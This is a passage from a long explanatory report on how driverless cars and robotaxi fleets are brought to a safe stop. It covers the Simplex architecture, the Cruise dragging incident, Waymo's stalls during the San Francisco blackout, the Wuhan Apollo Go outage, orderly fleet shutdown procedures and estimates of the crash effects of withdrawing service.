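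California therefore concentrates on the people outside the car. The company must continuously monitor each driverless car over a link that includes a backup network. It must explain what the car does if that link fails and which staff deal with a car that has stopped. Passengers need a way to talk to those staff. Since July 2026, operators of driverless vehicles under 10,001 pounds have also had to certify that emergency workers can reach someone within 30 seconds, by telephone or through the car. That person must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, let a firefighter move it, or move it as directed.

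Whether passengers should get out depends on where the car is. On a city street, the car can unlock its doors and passengers can leave on the kerb side. In a live freeway lane, getting out may be more dangerous than staying belted in until traffic slows, unless there is smoke in the cabin. Staff can judge this if their link to the car works. If the same fault stopped the car and cut the link, passengers need recorded instructions and doors that open by hand. A car stopped in a live lane may count as having reached a minimal risk condition while the people inside are still in considerable danger.

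### A simple controller behind a complex one

Nobody can prove that a large driving model will behave correctly in every situation. In *Using simplicity to control complexity*, Lui Sha (2001) offered a way to use components that can't be proven correct. The design, called the Simplex architecture, switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, says it combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one while gaining the features of the other.

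Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with an example about sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a slow program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not alter any item, and they set a timer. If the fast program finishes in time, a quick check shows whether the list is in order. If it is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

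When software steers a vehicle, there may be no way to check whether a command is the right one. Sha proposes an easier check, which is whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. If it could not, the system rejects the command. Otherwise the system carries it out, even if it is a poor one. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The 777 is supposed to stay within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

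For a car, one version of the recovery condition would be:

speed × takeover time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) ≤ distance known to be clear

With a takeover time of half a second, braking at 4 m/s² and 150 metres of clear road, the highest permissible speed is about 118 km/h. The complex model could drive freely below that speed, but the system would block any command to go faster until it confirmed more clear road. The main benefit is that the system ensures the car can stop before anything fails, instead of having to find a way to stop it afterwards.

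The hard part is establishing the "distance known to be clear". The 777's backup depends mainly on the state of the aircraft itself, which instruments can measure. A car's backup also has to detect whether someone is standing in the road. Checking that a path is clear takes a large part of the perception for which the car needed a complex model, unlike checking that a list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. A simple controller that cannot detect obstacles can guarantee only that the car will brake smoothly, not that it will stop before hitting something.

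One remedy is a cruder detector that uses its own radar or lidar to find solid objects without classifying them. It is easier to check than a neural network, but it may brake hard for a cloud of steam, and a driver behind may not stop in time. Another is for the main model to keep sending the fallback an updated stopping path to follow if the model fails. That path accounts for the bend in the road and the parked van, but not for the motorcyclist who changes lanes four seconds later. It makes sense to use both, with the stored path for steering and the crude detector for emergencies. Waymo's AI-based checking layer probably isn't a simple controller in Sha's sense, though it may work very well.

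Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part must always run on time. In a car, this means separate power, computing and sensors, and a second way to brake and steer. Two computers running the same software protect against a failed chip but not a bug, since both will produce the same error.

Two computers are much more likely to fail together if even a few of their failures have a shared cause. Suppose each computer fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 100 million. If just 1% of failures come from something they share, such as a cooling pump, the chance rises to about one in a million, or 100 times as high. Improving either computer would barely help, so engineers would do better to look for shared causes of failure.

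### When the stopping manoeuvre causes the injury

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The car braked but hit her, and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at roughly 7 miles an hour. She was seriously hurt. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month.

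Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024 along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car's software had classified the collision as a side impact, and was programmed to respond to side impacts by moving the car out of traffic. The woman's lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras, but the software did not track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without finding out more.

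No component had to break for this to happen. The car was trying to stop outside the active lanes, as regulators generally prefer, and the attempt caused some of the injury. The manoeuvre lasted only seconds, so remote staff had little chance to intervene. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so the cars would stay put after a similar collision.

The simplest rule would be for the car to stay put after every impact, which requires no perception beyond a sensor that detects the impact. But this would leave cars in freeway lanes after minor scrapes, exposing their passengers to a much worse crash. A sensible compromise depends on speed. On a city street, where waiting does little harm, the car should remain still until a person has looked underneath and around it. On a freeway, the car is far less likely to have a pedestrian under it and far more likely to be hit from behind,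 so the case for moving to the shoulder is stronger.

Even if the UN lane-keeping regulation had applied, it might not have prevented the dragging. It forbids a car to move off by itself after a minimum risk manoeuvre, but allows the system to continue operating and set off again after emergency braking. A separate provision says the system must respond to a collision as traffic law requires, for example by stopping, if a competent and careful driver would have recognised the collision. That would probably cover the Cruise case, but a car can comply only if its software identifies what has happened.

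Newer rules put more of this burden on the manufacturer. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems, which require audited safety management throughout a system's life and evidence that it poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026). The binding version, numbered 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), covers the countries that apply it, and a parallel text serves as a template for others, including the United States and China. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026), an overview from shortly before the vote, lists safe fallback strategies among the technical requirements. Overall, a system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

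The drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring in service than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. This approach suits safe stopping because the best place to stop changes from one street to the next, but it works only if regulators hear about bad stops. In April 2026, SAE International pointed out that the draft required manufacturers to report a failure to reach the stopped condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place or conflicts with other road users on the way there (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Regulators would hear about a crash like Cruise's anyway, but under that wording the near misses that might have warned of it could have gone unreported.

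### A heavy truck on a motorway

A 40-tonne truck at 90 km/h carries nearly ten times the energy of a two-tonne car at 130 km/h. If it brakes at 2 m/s², to protect its load and stay stable on a wet road, it needs 12.5 seconds and 156 metres to stop, about the same distance as the car needs from its higher speed. Finding a safe place to stop is much harder for the truck, because an articulated truck can be more than 16 metres long, so it needs a bigger gap to change lanes and barely fits on many shoulders. The UN regulation allows a vehicle to stop on the lane marking if the shoulder is too narrow, which is better than blocking a whole lane but leaves the vehicle next to passing traffic.

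The regulation accounts for some of this. At 60 km/h, a heavy vehicle must keep 40 metres behind the one in front, compared with about 27 for a car. If the vehicle pulls a trailer, the manufacturer has to show that its sensors work with one attached. This is difficult because hauliers swap trailers constantly and the trailer blocks the view behind.

Under the 2023 text, only cars and light vans may begin an ordinary lane change under automated control, but any vehicle going faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during a stopping manoeuvre. Apart from swerving to avoid a crash, a heavy truck's automated system would therefore change lanes only after something had gone wrong. That would be a risky time for a first attempt, so the manufacturer would need to practise these lane changes extensively on test tracks.

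A driverless truck also presents problems after it stops. US federal rules give the driver of a truck stopped on a highway ten minutes to set out warning triangles or flares, but a driverless truck has nobody to do this. The truck may also be unable to leave the highway. California restricts driverless heavy trucks to routes that are legal for their size and weight. If an official detour would break a height, length or weight limit, the company must ensure that the truck can park legally while someone works out whether it can get through. The state also requires half a million test miles with a driver and another half million without one before such a truck can enter service, compared with 50,000 for a car.

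For a city robotaxi, a simple fallback controller that can brake in a straight line will often be enough. A truck on a motorway may have to go several kilometres to reach a stopping place big enough for it, so its fallback needs to steer, change lanes and sense the road for minutes at a time. That makes it nearly a second automated driving system, with most of the complexity that Sha's design was supposed to keep out of the fallback.

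### Breaking the car on purpose

Engineers test a fallback by deliberately causing the fault it is meant to handle, a method called fault injection. On a closed track, they might cut power to the main computer at 100 km/h, freeze one camera's picture, delay messages to the brakes or disconnect the network. They record how long the car takes to detect the fault, whether it stays in its lane, where it stops and whether the passenger hears anything useful. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to declare which severe failures trigger an immediate stop, so that list is a good place to start.

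Hardware faults are easy to simulate, but to simulate a mistaken model, engineers have to leave every component running and corrupt the software's data, for instance by deleting a pedestrian from its list of nearby objects. A good fallback should still brake for that pedestrian. The Cruise car could have passed a test that only disconnected sensors and computers, because it was able to pull over. A useful test would have put a dummy under the chassis and made the software register a frontal collision as a side impact.

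Testing 20 possible faults in 50 road situations takes 1,000 runs. Testing every pair of those faults adds another 9,500, because there are 190 pairs. Pairs matter because one overheated compartment can disable two components at once. Most of these runs have to be simulated, and a simulation is only as good as its model of tyres, brakes and sensors. The June 2026 UN rules require virtual testing tools to meet credibility criteria. Some track tests should also repeat simulated ones to check whether the stopping distances agree.

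Public roads provide a little more evidence. California used to require companies to report every time a test driver switched the system off, but many of those interventions were routine or precautionary, and the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report only when a test driver takes over because a malfunction has stopped the system from driving reliably. These reports are a better measure of how often the main system breaks, but a poor measure of the fallback, because the test driver took over each time instead of the fallback.

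## How to take a whole fleet off the road

A driverless car that stops at a dead traffic light and contacts a remote assistant for advice is usually a minor nuisance. Other drivers go round it, and the assistant soon tells it to continue. If hundreds of cars do this in the same hour, the assistants fall behind, traffic backs up and the cars start to block one another, even though each car may be working as its engineers intended.

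### What the cars have in common

Independent breakdowns are easy to plan for. If each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of needing help at any given moment, typically about eight will need it at once, and the chance of more than 20 is below one in 10,000. The capacity to help 20 cars at a time is therefore almost always enough. That estimate doesn't apply to a common-cause failure, because the same problem that stops one car stops the others too.

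Cars in a fleet run the same software, so if the driving model misreads a scene in one car, it will probably do so in every car that encounters that scene. The cars also use the same mobile networks, and a car that has lost its connection can't signal for help. They share one pool of remote staff and the same few depots.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The blackout that stranded Waymo's cars that Saturday began with a substation fire and cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025). Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, make it possible to reconstruct the day. Waymo (2026) submitted the first in January. The city responded two weeks later with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which also gives the views of the fire, police and emergency management departments.

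| Time | Waymo's account | The city's account |
|---|---|---|
| From noon | Some signals go dark, and the cars cope | |
| 2:20 p.m. | | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Some cars return to depots because Waymo's own sites have lost power | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for help rise far above normal | |
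| 5:14 p.m. | | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 p.m. | | Firefighters go to a second fire, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and hurries to park or recall its cars | Staff call again to ask when Waymo's crew will reach the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | | Reports about the cars reach their highest volume |
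| Next day | Rides resume, except where the power is still out | |

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go and waits for the answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the blackout, that it had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests came faster than staff could answer them.

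This partly explains what puzzled outside experts at the time. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith considered three explanations: the cars had lost contact with the staff, the cars were rejecting the staff's suggestions, or the company had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's account best fits the third, although a shortage of staff would look much the same. Smith, a legal scholar who has worked on the SAE definitions, also doubts that a car should count as Level 4 if it pauses in a live lane until a person helps it. A Level 4 system is supposed to be its own fallback, but the cars at those intersections relied on people in an office.

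A total of 829 Waymo cars drove in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had 1,593 stoppage events, an average of nearly two per car. A stoppage event is California's term for a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently because it had counted stops as cars. Waymo reported that the car drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops. Crews retrieved the cars by hand in the remaining cases, including some cars that had parked out of the way.

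The 96% figure doesn't account for how long each stop lasted, so a car that blocked a street for 40 minutes and then drove off would count as a success. Every stop lasted at least two minutes, so the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total, and possibly several times that. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

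Waymo and the city disagree about when the trouble began. Waymo reported no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours and said the surge began at about 5 p.m. By then, the firefighters at the substation had already moved a car, and dispatchers had been calling the hotline since about 3 p.m. Both accounts could be right if the early cases were few or had other causes, but those cases were also the best warning available.

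Waymo and SFMTA also disagree about the scale. Waymo knew of two occasions on which emergency workers had moved its cars, while SFMTA found at least four. Waymo cautioned that its 1,593 stops include ordinary ones, such as waiting at a congested merge. The city had 42 separate incident reports from between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a car blocked public transport, and one of these blockages delayed a transit vehicle for 41 minutes. City staff were too busy to record everything, so the number of stops that did some harm is probably well above 42 and well below 1,593.

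The hotline figures are harder to dispute. Dispatchers called Waymo's line for emergency workers 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The same dispatchers were handling the city's emergency calls, which were about 40% above normal.

Suspending rides did not clear the streets. Reports were most frequent in the two hours afterwards, though some may have been about cars that had already been there for a while. A car with no passenger still has to drive somewhere, and on the way it encounters the same dark traffic signals and sends the same queries.

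### How quickly a queue forms

Waymo has not published how often its cars asked for help during the blackout or how fast staff answered, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose all 829 cars are on the road at once, which overstates the real number. Suppose also that each car asks for help after every ten minutes of driving and stays put until it gets an answer.

If every car were moving, they would make 83 requests a minute. If staff can clear only 60, a queue forms. It doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car makes no new requests. It levels off when the cars still driving make exactly as many requests as the staff can clear:

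cars driving = requests cleared per minute × minutes of driving between requests

cars waiting = all cars − cars driving

average wait = cars waiting ÷ requests cleared per minute

| Requests cleared per minute | Cars driving | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 600 | 229 | 3.8 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 529 | 17.6 minutes |

Halving the staff's capacity more than quadruples the wait. A rate of 60 requests a minute is not clearly pessimistic. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty in February 2026. If each request took 70 seconds, they could handle 60 a minute, but they would have no time for cars in other cities.

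The queue also forms quickly. In the case with 60 requests a minute, about 145 cars are waiting after ten minutes and nearly 200 after twenty. If a manager spends half an hour finding out what is wrong before making the decision, the queue will already be near its maximum length. Waymo suspended rides about 55 minutes after the surge began.

Once the staff are fully occupied, every extra car on the road adds one car to the queue. Doubling the fleet to 1,658 without adding staff would leave 1,058 waiting. Each car removed shortens the queue by one, which is the best argument for withdrawing part of a fleet early. If the company parks 229 of the 829 cars, the remaining 600 make no more requests than the staff can handle, and the queue disappears. Reducing how often each car makes a request also helps. If the staff clear 30 requests a minute, increasing the time between a car's requests from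 10 minutes to 20 cuts the number waiting from 529 to 229.

The order in which staff answer requests matters as much as their speed. If they take requests in the order they arrive, a car blocking an ambulance may wait behind 200 others causing little trouble. Smith pointed out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so clearing the jam might have required freeing particular cars first. Telling the second car in a line to go ahead doesn't help if the first car still can't move.

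### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The trouble in San Francisco began with the city itself, but in Wuhan, a city in central China, it seems to have begun with the cars. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service owned by the internet company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, while Carscoops (2026) put it at around 200.

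Some of the robotaxis in the Wuhan outage stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with vehicles passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were too frightened to get out. One man, identified as Mr Lu in HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, sat on an elevated road for nearly two hours as trucks sped past. The emergency button did not connect him to anyone. At around 10 p.m. his car moved to the shoulder by itself, but he didn't dare leave it, and police and a company driver reached him about an hour later.

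Police reported no injuries. Press accounts conflict on whether there were collisions, but several mention cars running into the back of stopped robotaxis. Such collisions were likely on an elevated road with no traffic lights.

There are two main explanations for the stop. According to NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, which summarises reports by Nikkei Asia and Reuters, a preliminary inquiry found that Baidu engineers had ordered cars to stop in place mid-journey to collect data. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary from July, instead attributes the stop to the cars losing contact with Baidu's cloud servers and halting in place as a precaution. Customer service staff also told passengers that night that the network was to blame.

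Investigators were due to finish their report by the end of May, and a city transport official had promised to publish the findings. In early September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), and no official finding appears to have come out since. The preliminary finding deserves more weight than the commentary, but it comes from press reports that relied at least partly on an unnamed source.

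If engineers did give the order, Wuhan is the closest thing so far to a real test of switching off a whole fleet at once. The cars apparently stopped as ordered. Mr Lu's car could evidently still drive, since it later drove itself to the shoulder, so the harm came from ordering cars to stop regardless of where they were. If the network failed instead, the mistake was in the standing instruction for what a car should do when it loses its connection. Either way, stopping in place was a poor choice for a car in the middle lane of an elevated road.

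A draft of China's mandatory safety standard, completed in June 2026, would require an automated driving system's onboard software to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance, according to the July commentary. Baidu stopped taking orders across Wuhan on 1 April, and regulators temporarily froze new robotaxi permits nationwide. Service returned in August, at first mainly in outlying districts with simpler traffic.

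### How stalled cars can cut off a city

A few hundred stopped cars delay traffic, but a large enough number could make parts of a city unreachable. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) simulated traffic on a multi-lane road immediately after hackers disable many cars at once. They found that they could predict the outcome using percolation theory, the mathematics of whether scattered gaps join up into a way through. They used it to build a formula that estimates road conditions from the density of disabled vehicles, applied the formula to Manhattan's streets, and concluded that the borough was vulnerable to such an attack.

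A simplified calculation shows why density matters so much. Take a one-way street with three lanes and divide each lane into spaces the length of a car, 12 to a block. A stalled car occupies each space with probability *p*, and the street is closed wherever three stalled cars stand side by side. Somebody driving 20 blocks passes 240 rows of spaces, so:

chance of getting through = (1 − *p*³)²⁴⁰

With stalled cars in 5% of the spaces, the driver's chance is 97%. It falls 18 percentage points to 79% when stalled cars fill 10% of the spaces, and another 64 points to 15% when they fill 20%. A company that doubled its fleet after a mass stop that caused no disaster could therefore badly misjudge the next one.

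The calculation leaves out working cars that get stuck behind the stalled ones. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020) includes them, and in its simulations the jams spread outwards from each blocked vehicle. The paper also describes a trade-off that applies to any fleet stop. Putting a car into a safe mode makes a collision less likely but worsens the local jam.

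Waymo's 829 cars were presumably far too few to cut San Francisco into disconnected areas, but a single car can block a one-lane street. Something like this happened during the second fire, when one car completely blocked Grant Avenue at Sacramento Street. Dark traffic signals had also stopped many of the cars at intersections, where each could obstruct two streets. Anyone planning a fleet stop should consider where the cars will be as well as how many there are.

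### The order of an orderly stop

A fleet stop is complete when no car is in a traffic lane. Telling every car to halt immediately is fastest, but it leaves cars stopped in traffic lanes. If the model can still be trusted to drive for another hour or so, a slower sequence is much safer.

The company should first stop assigning trips. This endangers nobody on the road, is easy to reverse, and prevents the problem from growing while people work out what is happening. If trips last 20 minutes and the cars are at random points in them, half the passengers will have arrived within 10 minutes and all within 20. Cars without passengers can look for somewhere to park straight away.

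Next, the company has to decide whether to let the remaining trips finish or cut them short. Finishing is usually better, because the passenger reaches their destination and the car still gets out of traffic. Cutting trips short makes sense if the fault is getting worse, or if the route goes through the area where cars are getting stuck. Even then, the car should continue to a place where a person can safely stand, which excludes an elevated road at night.

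Parking hundreds of cars is hard. At six metres each, 829 cars need about five kilometres of free kerb, and few city centres have that on a Saturday evening. Before an emergency, a company needs agreements with car parks and a map of streets to keep clear, such as approaches to hospitals and fire stations, evacuation routes, bus lanes and alleys that one car can block. It should also spread the cars out, since ten of them on one street may block traffic.

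The cars should then return to their depots in waves. A depot that can take in ten cars a minute needs 83 minutes for 829 cars, and if they all arrive at once, most will queue in the street. Waymo used waves in December, after directing its cars to pull over and park. Waves also let staff learn from the first group. If 20 cars set off and five get stuck, the rest of the fleet can stay where it is.

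Meanwhile, remote staff should deal first with cars blocking emergency vehicles, then with cars in fast traffic, then with cars blocking other robotaxis. Cars stopped beside an empty kerb can wait a little longer. Some cars will need a crew to fetch them. If each takes a crew half an hour, ten crews would need more than three hours to fetch the 63 that SFCTA counted in San Francisco.

If the model is too dangerous to keep driving, the slow sequence is wrong and each car has to rely on its own fallback. The company can still avoid some of the harm by stopping cars on quiet streets immediately and giving those on freeways time to reach an exit, if the fallback can drive that far.

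What happened in Wuhan suggests that the command to stop a fleet needs safeguards. An engineer collecting data should not be able to halt 100 cars in traffic. A company could require a second person to approve any order to stop in place, try the order on a handful of cars first, and program cars not to stop in a fast lane if they can reach the shoulder. These checks would delay the stop in a real emergency. One solution is to have a "finish and park" command that any shift manager can send to the whole fleet, and a separate "stop now" command that is much harder to send.

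Finally, some cars won't receive either command. Each car needs a standing instruction for when it loses its connection, and for most faults the sensible instruction is to continue to a good parking place and wait there. Otherwise, a network failure will cause the worst kind of fleet stop without anybody ordering it.

### Fixes, deadlines and drills

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an alert for staff when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly rise. It had also created a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there take the outage into account and send fewer confirmation requests. At the March hearing, the company apologised for the disruption and described further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

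These repairs are sensible, and the queue arithmetic suggests that having the cars ask for confirmation less often could help as much as hiring more people. But the first two repairs are specific to dead traffic signals. An earthquake that closed streets or a mobile network failure would produce different requests, or none at all, and the new alert might not go off. Fewer confirmations also mean that people check fewer of the cars' decisions at intersections where the signals are out.

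California has since set two deadlines. Companies must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds. When officials send a company an electronic message marking an emergency area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

The two-minute rule could have made a difference at the second fire in December. The city sent its first message about the area at 5:32 p.m., so Waymo would have had to redirect its cars by 5:34, before the first fire crew arrived at 5:36. Instead, a dispatcher called at 5:43 about the car on Grant Avenue and was still on hold at 5:53. But a car that is boxed in, or waiting for permission to cross a junction, can't always leave when ordered to, so the rule works best for cars that have not yet reached the area.

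Answering the phone should be the easy part. At five minutes each, the 31 calls that dispatchers made in five hours would have taken about half of one person's time. One person would not have been enough, because calls come in bunches and crews in the street ring the hotline too, but a handful of people with no other duties might have been. The ambulance also needed a field team. Staff first called about it at 5:28 p.m., and 27 minutes later they were still asking when a team would arrive.

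The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) asked the state to require each company to have an emergency plan that fits the size of its fleet and to update the plan as the fleet grows. Companies would have to consult local agencies on the plan and tell them how many stops their cars had made, where, and for how long. They would also have to test the plan with those agencies in tabletop exercises and, on request, with cars on real roads.

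A tabletop exercise could replay the December blackout with twice as many cars and no mobile network. Participants would quickly find out whether anyone has agreed on who may order the fleet to park and where 1,600 cars would go. A road exercise could measure how long a company takes to get every car out of a district's traffic lanes at three in the morning. It should include a stalled car that a firefighter has to move and several calls to the hotline at once.

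Companies may object that drills disrupt a service people rely on, but this objection is weak if the drills take place at night. They may also object that disclosing where cars stop exposes commercial information. Waymo initially claimed its stoppage data was confidential, then voluntarily released the December totals while reserving the right to withhold such data in future. This second objection has some merit, but a city can't plan around stopped cars without knowing where they tend to stop.

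Waymo had already failed to respond effectively to dispatchers six months before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, while the city's emergency centre was active, they called the company's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone, but it acted only after the mayor sent a text message. SFMTA has found that companies cooperate best when they are waiting for a permit, so it wants the state to make the planning compulsory.

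## How to estimate the harm while the service is gone

Getting a fleet off the streets ends the harm of stopping. The harm of absence then depends on how the people who would have ridden in those cars travel instead. Crashes will probably increase if they all switch to cars with human drivers, but will probably fall if they all take the train, because even very safe cars occasionally crash.

For a robotaxi service, a more exact version of the earlier multiplication is:

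H = m × (q × r_human − r_AV)

H is the number of extra injury crashes, and m is the number of driverless miles the company withdraws. The rates r_human and r_AV are injury crashes per mile for human drivers and for the model. The difficult term is q, the number of human-driven miles that replace each driverless mile. It is 1 if people drive exactly as far as the robotaxis would have, and 0 if no human driving replaces those miles.

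### What Waymo's figures imply

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is a reduction of 82%, or 841 crashes. The fleet covers more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). If human drivers replaced every one of those miles, the result would be:

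4 × (1 × 3.77 − 0.67) = 12.4 more injury crashes a week

If q were 0.6, the increase would be 6.4 a week. If q were about 0.18 (0.67 ÷ 3.77), withdrawal would not change the number of crashes, and if q were lower, withdrawal would reduce them.

Waymo estimates that its cars prevent 13 injury crashes a week, which in effect assumes that q is 1. The figure of 841, which Waymo has presented as the minimum number of people who avoided an injury, rests on the same assumption. If q had been 0.6 all along, the total would be about 430. The 841 is a fair summary of how safely the cars drive, but it probably overstates how many crashes the service has prevented.

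Withdrawing the service would also affect people who never use a robotaxi. About a fifth of the 841 crashes would have injured a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Nearly half would have been collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404.

### How passengers would travel instead

Part of the difficulty with q is that robotaxis drive many miles empty. In *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim (2026) found that the cars carried a passenger for only about 54% of the 86 million miles that Waymo reported to California regulators. When riders switch to driving themselves, they replace only the miles with a passenger, because no car has to come and pick them up.

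Human-driven Uber and Lyft cars also drive empty miles, but fewer than Waymo's. For every mile with a passenger, Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 miles empty, while Uber and Lyft cars in New York drive 0.49, according to a Hunter College report cited in Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic* (2026). If every Waymo passenger switched to Uber or Lyft, q would be 1.49 ÷ 1.71, or 0.87. If they all drove themselves, it would be 1 ÷ 1.71, or 0.58. Comparing different places is a little risky, but Abdelhalim cites an estimate that ordinary ride-hailing cars are empty for over 40% of their miles, which would put q for a switch to Uber or Lyft at about 0.9.

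The estimate also depends on what people choose instead. Giller, Young and Circella (2024), in *Correlates of Modal Substitution and Induced Travel of Ridehailing in California*, used a survey from 2018 and 2019 in which 2,458 passengers said what they would have done if ride-hailing had been unavailable for 7,333 trips. About 47% of the trips replaced public transport, carpooling, walking or cycling, and another 5.8% would not have happened, according to UC Davis' *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options*. People would have made the remaining trips, roughly 47%, by some other car.

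| What Waymo's passengers do | q | Injury crashes per week |
|---|---|---|
| All use human-driven ride-hailing | 0.87 | 10 more |
| All drive themselves | 0.58 | 6 more |
| 47% drive, and the rest walk, use transit or stay at home | 0.28 | 1 or 2 more |
| Nobody drives | 0 | 3 fewer |

The third row is probably too low for a suspension of Waymo alone, because Uber and Lyft would still be running. Carpools also involve some driving. Giller and colleagues found that longer trips were less likely to replace walking, cycling or transit, so people would drive a higher share of the miles than of the trips. The last row leaves out the risk that a driver hits somebody who is now walking.

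Some evidence suggests that many Waymo passengers would not go back to Uber if Waymo were withdrawn. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) tracked the emailed receipts of 268 Uber customers who started using Waymo in late 2025. Over a year, their Uber trips fell by 13.8%, while those of customers who never tried Waymo fell by 13.2%. Most of the Waymo rides therefore seem to have been in addition to Uber rides. They may have replaced driving or bus journeys, or been trips that people would not otherwise have made. These customers were unusually heavy users who had chosen to use Waymo, so a typical passenger might behave differently.

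The journalist David Zipper, a critic of robotaxis, argues that they could lead people to take many more car trips or give up public transport, so that total crashes rise even if each mile is safer, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026). If Zipper is right, q is low and withdrawing the cars does less harm than Waymo's figures suggest.

Waymo replies that it would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. This arithmetic is wrong and understates Waymo's case. At its reported crash rates, its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before crashes rose overall. That seems very unlikely across a whole city, but it could happen on some trips, such as short ones between two railway stations.

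The best way to find q is to look at what passengers do when the service stops. Abdelhalim notes that Waymo suspended service in Los Angeles in June 2025 because of civil unrest, and Wuhan went without Apollo Go for four months in 2026. A company could ask a sample of regular passengers how they travelled on each day of a suspension, then repeat the survey a month later, when some might have bought cars.

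### When other services disappeared

In May 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, rejected a proposal to let ride-hailing companies keep using their own background checks on drivers. Uber and Lyft left within days and stayed away for just over a year. Half a dozen new ride apps appeared, and start-ups were offering rides within a month, according to Axios' *What Minneapolis can learn from Uber and Lyft's year-long exit in Austin* (2024). But many passengers used the new apps less often than they had used Uber and Lyft.

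*Measuring the Impact of an Unanticipated Suspension of Ride-Sourcing in Austin, Texas* surveyed 1,840 people who had used Uber or Lyft in Austin. Among people the suspension inconvenienced, the probability of switching to a personal car rather than another ride service went up by 30%, according to the University of Michigan's *Evidence that Uber, Lyft reduce car ownership*. People who switched to a car may also have made 23% more trips.

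That last figure matters because the table assumes people make the same trips as before. If Waymo's passengers all drove themselves and made 23% more trips of the same length, q would rise from 0.58 to 0.72, and injury crashes would increase by about eight a week instead of six. This is plausible, since a car that someone has already paid for costs little to use again. But the researchers warn that their results don't apply to Austin as a whole or to other cities, and they surveyed travel, not crashes. The survey therefore can't show whether Austin's roads became more dangerous.

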